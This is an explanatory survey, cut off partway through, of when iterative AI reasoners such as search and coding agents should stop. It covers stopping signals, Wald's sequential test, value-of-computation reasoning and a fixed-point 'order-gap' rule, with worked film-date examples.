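# When should an iterative reasoner stop? Stopping criteria, state representation and stopping failures in AI systems

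## How a reasoning loop works and what it means to stop

An iterative reasoner is an AI system that works towards an answer in rounds. In each round it takes in new evidence, such as a document or the result of an action, combines it with what it already has, and then either starts another round or commits to an answer. Search assistants and coding agents work this way, as do some small networks that solve puzzles. Most iterative reasoners are built around a large language model, a neural network that produces text piece by piece and could answer in a single pass without the loop.

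Repeating the loop lets a system look for facts it could not have known to look for at the start, but unlike a single pass, it requires deciding when to stop. *Retrieval–Reasoning Processes for Multi-hop Question Answering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys systems that combine several documents to answer a question. It describes how these systems miss evidence they need if they stop too early, and how continuing too long makes prompts longer, slows replies and brings in more distracting material.

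### The parts of the loop

The loops differ a good deal in their machinery, but Guha, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026), in *State Representation and Termination for Recursive Reasoning Systems*, find the same parts in all of them. The state is everything the system carries from one round to the next. Expansion is the step that brings new evidence into the state. Consolidation refines the state using only what is already there, for example by resolving a contradiction or updating the best answer so far. Then a stopping rule maps the state to "continue" or "stop". If $\theta_t$ is the state at the start of round $t$ and $e_t$ is the new piece of evidence, one round computes

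$$\theta_{t+1} = Q(P_{e_t}(\theta_t)),$$

where $P$ stands for expansion and $Q$ for consolidation. The evidence usually depends on the state, because the system picks its next search in the light of what it has found so far. An early mistake can therefore do damage twice, once in the state and again in what the system goes looking for.

### Four systems

Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022), in *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions*, built a system called IRCoT for questions whose second search depends on the result of the first. One example asks in what country the roller coaster Lost Gravity was manufactured. The ride's encyclopedia page doesn't include the country, so a system has to learn that Mack Rides made it, then search for Mack Rides to find the answer, Germany. IRCoT first retrieves a few paragraphs using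 the question as the query. The language model then writes one sentence of reasoning, which becomes the next query, and the two steps repeat. Retrieval is the expansion step, writing the sentence is the consolidation step, and the state is the collected paragraphs (15 at most) plus the sentences so far. The loop ends when a sentence contains "answer is:" or after eight steps. The model then writes a new answer from the paragraphs.

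*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) treats stopping as one of the actions an agent can choose. The model alternates between a written thought, an action and an observation, and its state is the running text of all three. On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that need two or more Wikipedia passages, the model can search for a page, look up a phrase within it, or finish with an answer. Yao and colleagues capped each run at seven steps because they found that more steps did not help. Only 0.84% of the runs that ended correctly used all seven. Some runs never reached a useful stop because the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions, an error that Yao and colleagues describe as frequent and specific to ReAct.

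Recursive language models deal with documents too long for a model to read at once. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) describes a design that stores the document as a variable in a programming session. At first, the main model sees little more than the document's length and a short passage from its beginning. The model writes code that cuts out pieces, passes them to further language-model calls, and stores the results. Reading a piece is expansion, and combining the stored results is consolidation. The loop stops once the code sets a variable named Final. In practice, the model has to mark which of its outputs is the final answer, and Zhang and colleagues found this unreliable because the model sometimes submitted its plan as the answer.

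*Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) describes a model at the other end of the scale, the Tiny Recursive Model. This two-layer network repeatedly updates a hidden vector and a proposed solution to a puzzle, for up to 16 steps. Guha and colleagues count it as an instance of the same pattern, but it fits only loosely because it receives no outside evidence after the puzzle itself.

These systems also record their state in different forms. The Tiny Recursive Model has a hidden vector, a list of numbers that a person cannot read directly. IRCoT and ReAct carry a text trace, and a recursive language model carries both a text trace and program variables. A structured record, such as the epistemic state graph that Guha and colleagues propose, has separate places for claims, their sources and open questions.

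### One question, three rounds

One of the worked examples that Trivedi and colleagues wrote for IRCoT's prompt is the question of which film came out first, *The Night of Tricks* or *The Genealogy*. The answer is *The Night of Tricks*, which dates from 1939, while *The Genealogy* dates from 1979. Suppose a search agent has to find those dates itself. The run below is hypothetical, and so is the re-release in round 3. The last column gives the forced answer, which is the answer the system would give if it had to stop at that point.

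| Round | Expansion brings in | State after consolidation | Forced answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A page on *The Genealogy*: 1979 | One date; the other still open | *The Genealogy* (wrong) |
| 2 | A page on *The Night of Tricks*: 1939 | Both dates; 1939 is earlier | *The Night of Tricks* (correct) |
| 3 | A page on a re-release of *The Night of Tricks*: 1985 | 1985 has replaced 1939 | *The Genealogy* (wrong) |

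Stopping after round 1 is a premature stop, because one more round would have corrected the answer. Stopping after round 3 is a late stop, because the extra search spoiled an answer that was already right. Most late stops probably just waste a search without changing the answer, as would have happened here if round 3 had returned a page the agent had already read.

Both failures occur in recorded runs. *TASR* (Kieback, Amadasun and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which a model was asked for the title of a 1979 Shakespeare film in which a certain poet played a main character. After reading one paragraph, the model answered *Titus Andronicus*. The estimated chance that this was correct was 0.30, so a rule that stopped at anything above 0.25 would have accepted it. After reading the next paragraph, the model changed its answer to *The Tempest*, which was correct, and the estimate rose to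 0.81.

Zhang and colleagues describe a run that stopped too late. The model Qwen3-Coder had to list pairs of users who met some condition, and by the end of its first step it had built the list and stored it in a variable. It then checked the list, rebuilt it several times with fresh sub-calls, and finally wrote a new, wrong answer instead of using the stored one. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction of the method with the models DeepSeek v3.2 and Kimi K2, also reports redundant sub-calls. Checking is not itself the fault, since in another of Zhang and colleagues' runs GPT-5 found a name in one of 1,000 documents, confirmed it with two more calls, and stopped with the right answer.

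### Settled, sufficient and correct

A system can be "done" in three separate senses. Its state can be settled, meaning that further rounds no longer change it. Its evidence can be sufficient, meaning that the state contains every fact the answer requires. Its answer can be correct. Any one of these can hold without the other two, as the film question shows.

Suppose every search returns the same page on *The Genealogy*. The state stops changing, and the agent answers *The Genealogy* every round. The state is settled, but the evidence is insufficient and the answer is wrong. Kieback and colleagues saw something like this in roughly 3% of their runs, where the model repeated a wrong answer before it had received the paragraph it needed.

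Suppose the model has just received both dates but compared them incorrectly, and another round of consolidation would fix the mistake. The evidence is sufficient, but the answer is wrong and the state has not settled. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that models gave wrong answers to a non-trivial share of questions even with sufficient evidence, in some cases because they failed to combine the facts. The paper counts evidence as sufficient if it supports a plausible answer, whether or not that answer is true, so a page that misprinted 1939 as 1989 would still qualify.

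Finally, the agent might guess *The Night of Tricks* after round 1, knowing only the date of the other film. The answer is correct, but the evidence is insufficient and the next round could easily reverse the guess. The stronger models that Joren and colleagues tested were right 35–62% of the time when the evidence was insufficient. Joren and colleagues attribute most of this to answers the models had learned in training, though a guess between two options also has an even chance of being right.

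A running system has no answer key, so it cannot check whether its answer is correct, and every stopping rule must use something the system can observe as a proxy. It can observe that its state has stopped changing. It can also judge whether its evidence is sufficient, though with some error. The best automatic rater that Joren and colleagues tried agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 deliberately difficult cases, without seeing the reference answers.

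### What a stopping rule can read

A stopping signal is the number or judgement that a stopping rule uses. Published signals fall into about five families, which work quite differently on the film question.

- A budget is a fixed limit on rounds, tokens (the word pieces a model reads and writes) or searches, and it ignores what the state contains. Two searches happen to be ideal for the film question, but the same limit would cut short a question that needed four.
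- Confidence signals estimate how likely the current answer is to be right, often from the probabilities the model gives to the words of its answer. A confident model would stop after round 1, with the wrong film.
- Convergence signals measure change since the last round, for instance whether the answer has repeated. In the run above the answer flips every time, so this rule would still be searching after round 3. A subtler version from Guha and colleagues, the order-gap, tests whether swapping expansion and consolidation would alter the state; they caution that a small gap does not guarantee a correct answer.
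- Coverage signals check the evidence against a list of what the question requires. *HALT* (2026) asks whether the retrieved evidence covers each step of reasoning, which for the films means two dates, so such a rule would stop after round 2. It would also accept a misprinted date.
- A learned value of continuing comes from a model trained to predict whether another round is worth having. Stop-RAG, which Ji and colleagues place in this family, learns its estimate from complete retrieval runs.

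Budgets are by far the most common stopping criterion. Ji and colleagues tabulate eleven representative designs, and nine of them rely at least partly on a budget.

Some systems combine these families of stopping criteria. Kieback and colleagues stop the loop when an answer repeats and confidence reaches a minimum, or after five rounds at most. Some designs also account for searches that stop making progress. *Stateful Evidence-Driven Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Iterative Reasoning* (2026) uses one criterion to stop when the evidence is sufficient and another to stop when the system probably cannot answer the question within its limit. *When Deep Research Agents Stagnate* (2026) adds a third option besides continuing and stopping. A controller prompts the agent to search differently when new documents stop appearing but parts of the question remain uncovered.

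A stopping signal is useful only if something acts on it. In the experiments in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026), tool-using agents rarely stopped because they had judged their results useless, even when they could see a running count of those judgements.

### Why the first crossing decides

Most of these rules compare a signal with a threshold. If $s_t$ is the signal in round $t$ and $\lambda$ is the threshold, the system stops at

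$$\tau = \min\{t : s_t \ge \lambda\},$$

which is the first crossing, the first round at which the signal passes. Nothing after it counts. In the film run, a signal that wrongly passes in round 1 ends the run there, and it makes no difference how accurately the same signal would have judged round 2, because round 2 never happens. The opposite error is milder. A signal that wrongly fails to pass costs one more round, and usually gets another chance.

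Small error rates therefore compound over repeated checks. Suppose a stopping signal wrongly accepts one insufficient state in ten, and a run goes through four such states before the evidence is complete. If the errors are independent, the chance of getting past all four is $0.9^4$, or about 66%, so about a third of such runs would stop too early.

*When Should Multi-Round RAG Stop?* (Luo, 2026) describes a judge trained to decide, state by state, whether a search agent should stop. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a language model retrieved text to answer from.) On a standard measure of how well it ranked good stopping points above bad ones, the judge improved from 0.732 to 0.828, but the share of questions answered correctly fell from 36.5% to 31.5% because the judge stopped runs too soon at the threshold in use. A score averaged over all states can hide this problem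 because it includes judgements on states that the live system would never reach.

To find out how much the agent could gain from better stopping, Luo forced it to answer at each point of 200 recorded runs, without feeding those answers back into the runs. Of the agent's 523 searches, 143 began when the forced answer was already correct. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, since the test did not check whether the evidence was complete.

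Forced answers make it possible to calculate the oracle stop, the best stopping point for each question, chosen afterwards with the correct answer known. No real system can use it, but it shows how much any stopping rule could gain. Stopping at a correct answer wherever one existed would have raised the accuracy of Luo's agent from 46.5% to 51.5%. On the remaining 48.5% of questions, the agent had no correct answer at any of the points tested, so a better stopping rule alone could not have helped. A different oracle, which removed only needless searches and left accuracy unchanged, would have cut the number of searches by a quarter.

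## Optimal stopping: the theory of when more evidence is worth its cost

An oracle stop depends on knowing the correct answer, but a running system has only probabilities and costs to go on. Optimal stopping theory addresses how to decide when to stop under those conditions. One of its founding problems came from naval ordnance testing, where a trial with a fixed number of rounds could continue long after an experienced officer would have known the result. Abraham Wald's solution was the sequential probability ratio test, which evaluates the evidence after every observation and stops as soon as it is strong enough.

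### Wald's sequential test

The test chooses between two hypotheses, $P$ and $Q$. Each observation has a likelihood ratio: the probability of seeing it if $Q$ is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if $P$ is true. The test multiplies these ratios together as the observations arrive. If $r_n$ is the product after $n$ observations, the test continues while

$$A < r_n < B.$$

It chooses $P$ if the product falls to $A$ or below, and $Q$ if it rises to $B$ or above. The lecture notes *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003) derive limits on its errors. When $P$ is true, the test wrongly chooses $Q$ at most $1/B$ of the time, and when $Q$ is true, it wrongly chooses $P$ at most $A$ of the time. These limits cover the whole run, however often the test checks the evidence, so errors do not compound from round to round. (E-processes, a more recent tool, offer similar protection under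 weaker assumptions.)

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no other test whose two error rates are no higher needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. Such a test cannot need fewer on average under $P$ even if it takes more under $Q$.

Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely at the start, and each item of evidence independently points to the right one with probability 0.8. Each item then multiplies the odds of the answer it supports by 0.8/0.2 = 4. A rule that stops when one answer leads by three items is a sequential test with $B = 4^3 = 64$ and $A = 1/64$. It stops at odds of 64 to 1, so it is right 64 times in 65, or 98.5% of the time.

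The average length of a run follows from Wald's identity, under which the average total equals the average number of items times the average contribution of each. At the stop, the right answer is three ahead with probability 64/65 and three behind with probability 1/65, so its average lead is 2.91. Each item adds an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 to that lead, so a run takes 2.91/0.6 = 4.85 items on average.

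A majority vote over a fixed number of items needs 11 items to match this accuracy, since nine give only 98.0%. The sequential rule uses less than half as many items on average, although 2.5% of runs need more than 11. About 52% of runs stop after three.

### How much the state has to hold

The rule in this example stores only the lead, a single integer, between rounds, so it gives the same decision for a count of 13 to 10 as for 3 to 0. The lead is a sufficient statistic, meaning a summary of the evidence that gives the hypotheses the same probabilities as the full record would. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2012), in *Selecting Computations*, work through a similar case and point out that the lead also fixes the probabilities of all future results. The decision whether to continue can therefore depend on the lead alone.

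If the count is tied after 20 items, the system is back where it began, because the money already spent can't be recovered. If the first item was worth buying, so is the next. The model therefore implies no fixed budget, and a run can last arbitrarily long, although very long runs are extremely rare.

The lead is enough only because the reliability of the evidence is known. If it is unknown, a count of 13 to 10 suggests a much less reliable source than a count of 3 to 0, so the state must include both counts. With that kind of uncertainty, the theory can produce a budget after all. Hay and colleagues consider a choice between an option of known value and one whose success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each sample costs $c$, the best policy never takes more than $1/(4c) - 3$ samples, which is 22 when a sample costs 0.01.

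Many problems have no short summary. *Search as Computation Allocation* (Tuisov, 2026) handles the general case by using the whole transcript of past steps and results as the state. This always works in principle, but the number of possible transcripts grows exponentially with the length of the run.

Independence matters even more than known reliability. Suppose the items are web pages that all copy one source, which is right 80% of the time. The first three pages agree, so the lead reaches three and the rule stops with a calculated accuracy of 98.5%, although the real accuracy is 80%. Reading more pages would widen the gap. Ten agreeing pages would imply odds of about a million to one that the answer is right, although it would still be wrong one time in five.

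*Capability-Gated Planning* (Hassoon and Dredze, 2026) analyses a related problem in which one hidden factor, fixed for the whole run, may reverse every reading an agent can take. Repeated readings can establish what the instrument shows, but not whether that is the right answer. An agent that allows for the hidden factor stays below its confidence threshold for as long as it relies on that instrument. An agent that treats the readings as independent soon crosses the threshold, possibly with the wrong answer. To distinguish copies of the same evidence from independent evidence, the state has to record where each item came from, and a state that stores only the lead does not.

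### Putting a price on evidence

Wald's test minimises the evidence needed for given error rates, but someone still has to choose those rates, and the right choice depends on what evidence costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, and each rule's score is its accuracy minus the cost of the items it uses. With the same 80% evidence, the rules compare as follows.

| Stop at a lead of | Accuracy | Average items | Net value at 0.05 per item | Net value at 0.01 per item |
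|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 1.00 | 0.750 | 0.790 |
| 2 | 94.1% | 2.94 | **0.794** | 0.912 |
| 3 | 98.5% | 4.85 | 0.742 | **0.936** |
| 4 | 99.6% | 6.61 | 0.665 | 0.930 |

A lead of two is best at the higher cost of evidence, and a lead of three at the lower one. Anyone who sets a confidence threshold implicitly assigns such a cost.

Backward induction finds the best rule directly. It starts from the last possible round, where the system has to answer, and works back to the beginning. Tuisov states the method in terms of expected loss. In terms of accuracy, if $p(h)$ is the chance that the best answer after record $h$ is right, $c$ is the cost of another item and $h'$ is the record with that item added, then the value of being at $h$ is

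$$V(h) = \max\{\,p(h),\; \mathbb{E}[V(h')] - c\,\}.$$

The system stops if the first term is at least as large as the second. If several searches are available, the second term uses the best one.

Suppose the system can examine at most three items, at 0.05 each. If the first two agree, accuracy is 94.1% and a third item cannot change the answer, so the system should stop. If they disagree, a third item raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, for a net value of 0.75 after subtracting the 0.05, so the system should continue.

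One round earlier, after one item, stopping is worth 0.80. The second item will agree with the first 68% of the time, so continuing is worth 0.68 × 0.941 + 0.32 × 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.83, and the system should continue. It should also collect the first item, since doing so is worth 0.83 − 0.05 = 0.78, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

Tuisov proves that backward induction gives an optimal policy whenever the numbers of rounds and possible results are finite, but solving its equations is generally as hard as the search problem they are supposed to manage. Reches, Kalech and Stern (2011), in *When to Stop?*, studied decisions in which information arrives over time and proved that computing the best moment to decide is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case.

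### The value of computation, and why one step is not enough

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald applied the same reasoning to a program's own calculations in their work on metareasoning, or reasoning about what to compute. *Learning to select computations* (2017) summarizes their central concept, the value of a computation, as the expected improvement in the decision if the system performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus the cost of all the computing involved. When no available computation has positive value, the system should stop and act.

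The condition "continues optimally" is difficult to evaluate because it requires the whole backward induction. A common shortcut is to evaluate each step as if it were the last, which gives a one-step value of $\mathbb{E}[p(h')] - p(h) - c$ in the notation above.

The one-step rule can fail badly on the two-film question. Assume that one release date alone gives no hint of which film is earlier. The answer is then right 50% of the time with no dates or one date, and every time with both. If each search costs 0.05, the one-step value of the first search is 0.50 − 0.50 − 0.05 = −0.05, so a reasoner following the rule guesses without searching. Two searches would have cost 0.10 and raised accuracy by 0.50, for a net gain of 0.40.

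Something similar happens with the 80% evidence. When one answer leads by one, the next item either supports it or produces a tie, and the system has no reason to switch answers in either case. One more item therefore leaves average accuracy at exactly 80%, so the one-step rule stops at a lead of one whatever the price. At 0.01 per item, it earns 0.790, whereas stopping at a lead of three would earn 0.936.

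The one-step rule can stop too early but never too late, since Hay and colleagues prove that whenever it recommends another computation, the optimal policy also continues. Its recommendation to stop is less reliable because it often takes more than one new result to change a decision. They also show that stopping is safe if the one-step rule would stop in the present state and in every state the system could reach from it. The film question doesn't meet this condition, because after one date is found, the second search is worth 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45 and the rule would continue. Similarly, the approximation that Reches and colleagues propose guarantees an optimal decision only when it recommends waiting.

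Looking two or three steps ahead would solve the film question, but no fixed number of steps is enough for every problem. Hassoon and Dredze construct cases in which an agent can always take a weak reading, or can complete a series of preparatory steps that reveal nothing themselves but make an exact reading possible. If the series is longer than the agent's horizon, an agent that scores actions by information per unit of cost always chooses the weak reading. For any fixed horizon, its expected cost can be arbitrarily many times the optimum.

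They also tested the idea in 100 simulated worlds that required two preparatory steps. The agent that looked one step ahead never reached its confidence target and used its whole budget on weak readings. A planner that counted the value of preparation succeeded in all 100, using an average of 9.2 out of a budget of 30. Hassoon and Dredze designed these worlds to expose the flaw and do not argue that such problems are common. But search agents do meet a mild version. In the Lost Gravity question, the first search is useful mainly because it makes the second possible.

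The shortcut can still be useful despite these results. In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald concluded that the single-step assumption is untenable in general. Yet their Othello program, which relied on it, soundly beat a standard alpha-beta search that scored positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer positions.

A reduction in uncertainty is also an unreliable reason to continue. At a lead of one, the next item reduces uncertainty about the answer by about 0.18 bits on average but adds nothing to accuracy. Tuisov shows that the expected reduction in uncertainty equals the one-step value only when the system's final output is a probability forecast scored logarithmically. When the system must choose a single best answer, a rule that picks the most informative computation can end up with an arbitrarily small fraction of the available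 value.

### The cost of deciding when to stop

Estimating the value of another search takes time that the system could have spent searching. If the system should weigh the resources that searching uses, it seems that it should also weigh the resources used in that weighing, and so on without end. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, illustrates this regress with the decision of how much to save for retirement. The basic problem includes only amounts of money. A fuller description adds ways of deliberating about the amount, and a still fuller one adds ways of choosing how to deliberate. It is unclear which of these problems the person actually faces. In practice people do stop somewhere, and Lin, in *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, describes the task as explaining what makes it rational to stop there.

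Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, responds to the regress by extending it beyond every finite level, and argues that the result is a consistent description of the agent's options. Thorstad doubts that this is very relevant to real agents of limited ability, because the effort required for each extra level rises quickly while the benefit soon shrinks.

Another reply is satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough. A fixed confidence threshold is one example. Thorstad objects that someone has to choose what counts as good enough, and that choice can itself require deliberation. He prefers to judge each level separately. On this view, stopping is rational if it is the best option at its own level, however the agent came to choose it. A good method of deliberation will still sometimes produce a bad decision.

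For people who build AI systems, the most useful reply to this regress is probably the one Russell and Subramanian give in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995). They observe that choosing the best computations for each decision is often harder than the decision itself, so they look for the best program that a given machine can run across all the situations it will meet. The designer does the heavy computation in advance, and the running system applies a rule that needs little computation. This mostly moves the regress to the designer, who also has to decide when to stop tuning, but the work of tuning is now shared among all the runs that use the rule. The rule may also work less well if the situations the system meets differ from those the designer planned for.

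### What a language model does not supply

The worked examples relied on numbers that a search agent built on a language model doesn't have, such as a 0.8 probability that a page is right. The probability the agent assigns to its own answer can't replace that number, because a likelihood is the probability of the evidence under each possible answer. The agent's evidence is often not independent, since web pages copy one another and an early mistake can affect every later search. Few users say how bad a wrong answer would be compared with another minute of waiting.

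The theory also assumes that the system uses new evidence well. Tuisov proves that, leaving cost aside, one more computation never makes the decision worse in expectation, because an ideal reasoner could always ignore the result. Language models have no such guarantee, and in the hypothetical film run the third search spoiled a correct answer. A stopping rule for a language model therefore has to allow for the chance that more evidence will make the answer worse.

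One way round the missing probabilities is to learn the value of continuing from past runs, as Stop-RAG does for retrieval. Jiang, Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *FrankenReport*, apply this idea to long research reports. Their system decides separately for each section of a report how much work to do:

- **Sketch** is a draft from the model's own knowledge, ready after about 16 seconds. It counts as free.
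- **Verify** adds one round of retrieval. It is ready after about 24 seconds and costs one unit.
- **Expand** runs a full research process, in which one model asks questions over several turns and another retrieves documents to answer them. It costs about four units.

To train the system, Jiang and colleagues produced all three drafts for 17,106 sections, from 1,000 prompts, and scored each draft on five measures of quality. They then trained a smaller language model to predict the gain from further work. For a query $x$, a short plan of the section $g$ and a current draft $y^{(s)}$, it estimates

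$$\mathrm{EVC}^{(s \to t)} = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Q(x, y^{(t)}) - Q(x, y^{(s)}) \mid x, g, y^{(s)}\right],$$

where $Q$ is the quality score and $t$ is a later stage. EVC stands for expected value of computation, and the system weighs it against the cost of the extra stage.

Since $t$ need not be the next stage, the system can estimate the value of the whole move from Sketch to Expand. This matters for coherence, which averaged 4.39 out of five for Sketch, 4.31 for Verify and 4.48 for Expand. A rule based only on the next stage would, on average, stop at Sketch because coherence falls at Verify. The drop also shows that extra evidence can do harm, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to loosely relevant material disrupting a fluent draft.

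In simulations with tight budgets, the system gained up to four times as much quality as random allocation. It also did better than extending the shortest drafts first or improving the drafts that GPT-5-mini scored lowest. On coherence, a tenth of the budget recovered more than 90% of the full pipeline's performance, although there was little to recover. The budgets measure waiting time, so they do not translate directly into savings in computing. The system sometimes starts a later stage before deciding whether it is needed.

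The quality scores are also only a proxy for what readers want. Jiang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate the drafts, and the best weighted combination of the five scores correlated with their ratings at 0.58. Expand most often received the top rating, but for some sections people preferred the Sketch.

Gains in factuality were the hardest to predict. The correlation between the predicted and actual gain from Sketch to Expand was 0.87 for organisation and 0.70 for coherence, but only 0.28 for factuality. Jiang and colleagues explain that poor structure is visible in a draft, whereas a gain in factuality depends on evidence the system has not yet retrieved. Yet the extra work improved factuality by the largest proportion, raising the average score from 0.60 to 0.75.

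## Stopping when the state settles: fixed points and the order-gap

A search agent rarely has the probabilities that optimal stopping theory needs, but it can always compare its state with the state one round earlier. It can then stop when the two are nearly the same, without estimating whether the answer is right or weighing the resources another search would use. However, the agent cannot tell from a small change in one round how much the state would change over all later rounds.

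### What a small change can hide

In one well-understood case, the last change does limit all the later ones. A contraction is an update that brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. If $T$ is the update and $\rho$ is a number below 1, then for all states $x$ and $y$

$$\|T(x) - T(y)\| \le \rho\,\|x - y\|.$$

A contraction has exactly one fixed point $x^*$, a state that the update leaves alone, and repeated updates approach it from any starting point. Each round leaves at most a fraction $\rho$ of the remaining distance. Since the old distance is at most the last change plus the new distance, it follows that

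$$\|x_{t+1} - x^*\| \le \frac{\rho}{1-\rho}\,\|x_{t+1} - x_t\|.$$

The multiplier is 1 when $\rho$ is 0.5, 9 when $\rho$ is 0.9 and 99 when $\rho$ is 0.99. For example, suppose the state is a single number that starts at 1 and is multiplied by $\rho$ each round, so its fixed point is 0. The system stops once a round changes the state by 0.01 or less. With $\rho = 0.9$, it stops after 23 rounds, when the state is 0.089. With $\rho = 0.99$, it stops after the first round, when the state is 0.99 and 99% of the distance to the fixed point remains.

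Guaranteeing a remaining distance of at most 0.01 would require a threshold of about 0.0011 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second. Choosing the threshold therefore requires knowing $\rho$, but a run provides only a lower bound on it, because the ratio of one change to the previous one can never exceed $\rho$. If one part of the state settles quickly and another slowly, the quick part may dominate the early changes and make the whole system look fast.

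Without a contraction, the state may never settle, even if its change per round shrinks to zero. For example, a state that moves by $1/t$ in round $t$, always in the same direction, moves only 0.01 in round 100 but another 0.69 over the next 100 rounds, and it keeps drifting without limit.

### Settling without a sign

No test can detect the last change in every process. Gold (1965), in *Limiting recursion*, calls a problem solved in the limit if an algorithm keeps producing guesses that, from some finite point on, are all correct and the same. Putnam (1965), in *Trial and Error Predicates and the Solution to a Problem of Mostowski*, considers machines that may change their answer any finite number of times, provided the last answer is right. Such a machine always reaches the right answer eventually, but its user has no general procedure for telling whether it will change its answer again.

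The standard example is the question of whether a given computer program ever finishes. A machine can start by answering "no", run the program step by step, and switch to "yes" if the program finishes. The machine changes its answer at most once, and its last answer is always right. If a second machine could always report when that answer had become final, the two together would decide for every program whether it finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible in 1936.

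A known limit on the number of changes helps only a little. A machine that has used up all its changes has finished, but one that has some left may still use them, as the example shows with a limit of one. Putnam showed that machines with such a limit can settle exactly those questions that are logical combinations (using "and", "or" and "not") of questions for which a program can confirm every "yes" in finite time.

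The same thing can happen when the state is a number. Ernst Specker constructed computable, increasing sequences of fractions that stay below a fixed bound, yet no program can calculate how many steps are enough to come within a given distance of the limit. For a contraction, we can calculate this from $\rho$ and the starting distance.

These results rule out a universal test, but a particular system may still have a reliable one. An agent searching 1,000 documents can read them all and know that nothing more will arrive. An agent searching the open web can't do this, so a rule that stops it when its state looks settled depends on an assumption about the documents it hasn't read.

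### The epistemic state graph

Measuring change requires a distance between states. A looped network's state is a vector, so researchers can measure its convergence directly. For text, someone has to define the distance. In May 2026, Guha and colleagues proposed replacing the text with a structured record, the epistemic state graph, and defining a stopping signal on it.

The graph has nodes for open questions, partial answers and claims extracted from documents. Typed edges record relations between them, such as one claim supporting or contradicting another, or an answer requiring a claim. Weights record confidence. A function $\varphi$ turns the whole graph into a list of numbers, so that we can measure the distance between two graphs.

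The two operations of the loop then become edits to the graph:

- **Expansion** adds the claims found in a new piece of text and links them to existing nodes. If the text resolves an open question, that node becomes a partial answer.
- **Consolidation** removes or downweights the less confident of two contradictory claims, merges duplicates, and shifts weight towards the best partial answer.

In the two-film question, the graph after one search would contain the claim that *The Genealogy* dates from 1979 and an open question about the other film. A text trace might contain the same date without showing what is missing. The graph also has limits. For example, its edges connect pairs of nodes, so they may not be able to express that an answer needs both dates together.

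The choice of $\varphi$ matters. Changing 1939 to 1985 alters two digits in one claim but reverses the answer. If $\varphi$ places the graphs before and after this change close together, any distance-based signal will register the reversal as minor.

### Comparing two orders

The order-gap compares what happens if the system reads a document and then consolidates with what happens if it consolidates first and then reads. For a state $\theta$, evidence $e$, expansion $P_e$ and consolidation $Q$, it is

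$$\Omega(\theta; e) = \|Q(P_e(\theta)) - P_e(Q(\theta))\|.$$

Suppose the film agent has one film's date, favours *The Genealogy*, and receives the page dating the other film to 1939. If it adds the page and then consolidates, it compares the dates and switches to *The Night of Tricks*. If it consolidates first, it has no second date to compare, so it still favours *The Genealogy* after adding the page. The two orders lead to different favoured answers, so the gap should be large. If the page only repeats what the graph already contains, both orders lead to the same state and the gap is zero.

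The stopping rule averages the gap over the last $w$ rounds, so that one uninformative document is less likely to end the run. The complete procedure needs a threshold $\varepsilon$, a window $w$ and a budget $T_{\max}$. Each round has four steps:

1. Obtain a piece of evidence.
2. Compute the state under both orders and record the distance between them.
3. Keep the state produced by expanding and then consolidating.
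4. Stop if there are at least $w$ recorded gaps and the last $w$ average $\varepsilon$ or less.

If the average never falls that low, the system stops at $T_{\max}$. The budget is still there, but as a fallback.

The order-gap is attractive for systems that accumulate material. An agent that keeps reading about unrelated films adds claims to its graph every round, so its state never stops changing. But if adding those claims doesn't affect how it consolidates, it makes no difference which step comes first, and the gap stays near zero. The system also needs no answer key and no training examples labelled with the right time to stop.

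Guha and colleagues propose two further uses. A system could wait to consolidate until the gaps since the last consolidation total more than some cost, and it could direct its searches towards open questions that the available evidence does not yet reach.

They estimate that computing the second order roughly doubles the computation needed for consolidation, which they expect to be small compared with that for expansion. But computing the second order also requires running expansion again, on the consolidated state. The agent doesn't have to retrieve the document again, but a language model that extracts claims in light of the current graph does have to reread it.

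### When a small gap means something

A gap can be small because the state has settled, or because the two operations commute, meaning their order makes no difference in any state. In the simplest case, the consolidation step does nothing, so both orders amount to expansion alone and the gap is zero in every state.

A consolidation step can also change the state a lot and still produce no gap. Suppose it halves every error in the state, and expansion acts linearly around the fixed point. Halving the error before reading a document has the same effect as halving it afterwards, so the gap is zero at any distance from the fixed point. The rule would stop as soon as its window was full, even though the consolidation step is a strong contraction.

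The main theorem of Guha and colleagues identifies when such cancellation can occur near the fixed point. Let the matrices $A$ and $B_e$ describe how consolidation and expansion act on a small displacement $x$ from the fixed point $\theta^*$, and assume that new evidence leaves $\theta^*$ itself unchanged. Then

$$\Omega(\theta^* + x; e) \approx \|\Sigma_e x\|, \qquad \Sigma_e = AB_e - B_eA.$$

The non-degeneracy condition is that, for every nonzero direction $v$ in the relevant part of the state space $W$, the system has some chance of finding an item $e$ for which $\Sigma_e v \ne 0$. In symbols,

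$$W \cap \bigcap_{e} \ker \Sigma_e = \{0\},$$

where $\ker \Sigma_e$ is the set of displacements that $\Sigma_e$ sends to zero, and $e$ ranges over the evidence the system might encounter. In words, every error that matters must show up in the gap for at least one possible document. Guha and colleagues stress that the condition is local. It concerns states already close to the fixed point and does not guarantee that a system will get there.

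### The stopping theorems

A longer companion paper proves guarantees for the stopping rule, under four main assumptions:

- Consolidation is a contraction with factor $\rho$.
- Expansion stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, and $\gamma = \rho L$ is below 1, so a full round still contracts.
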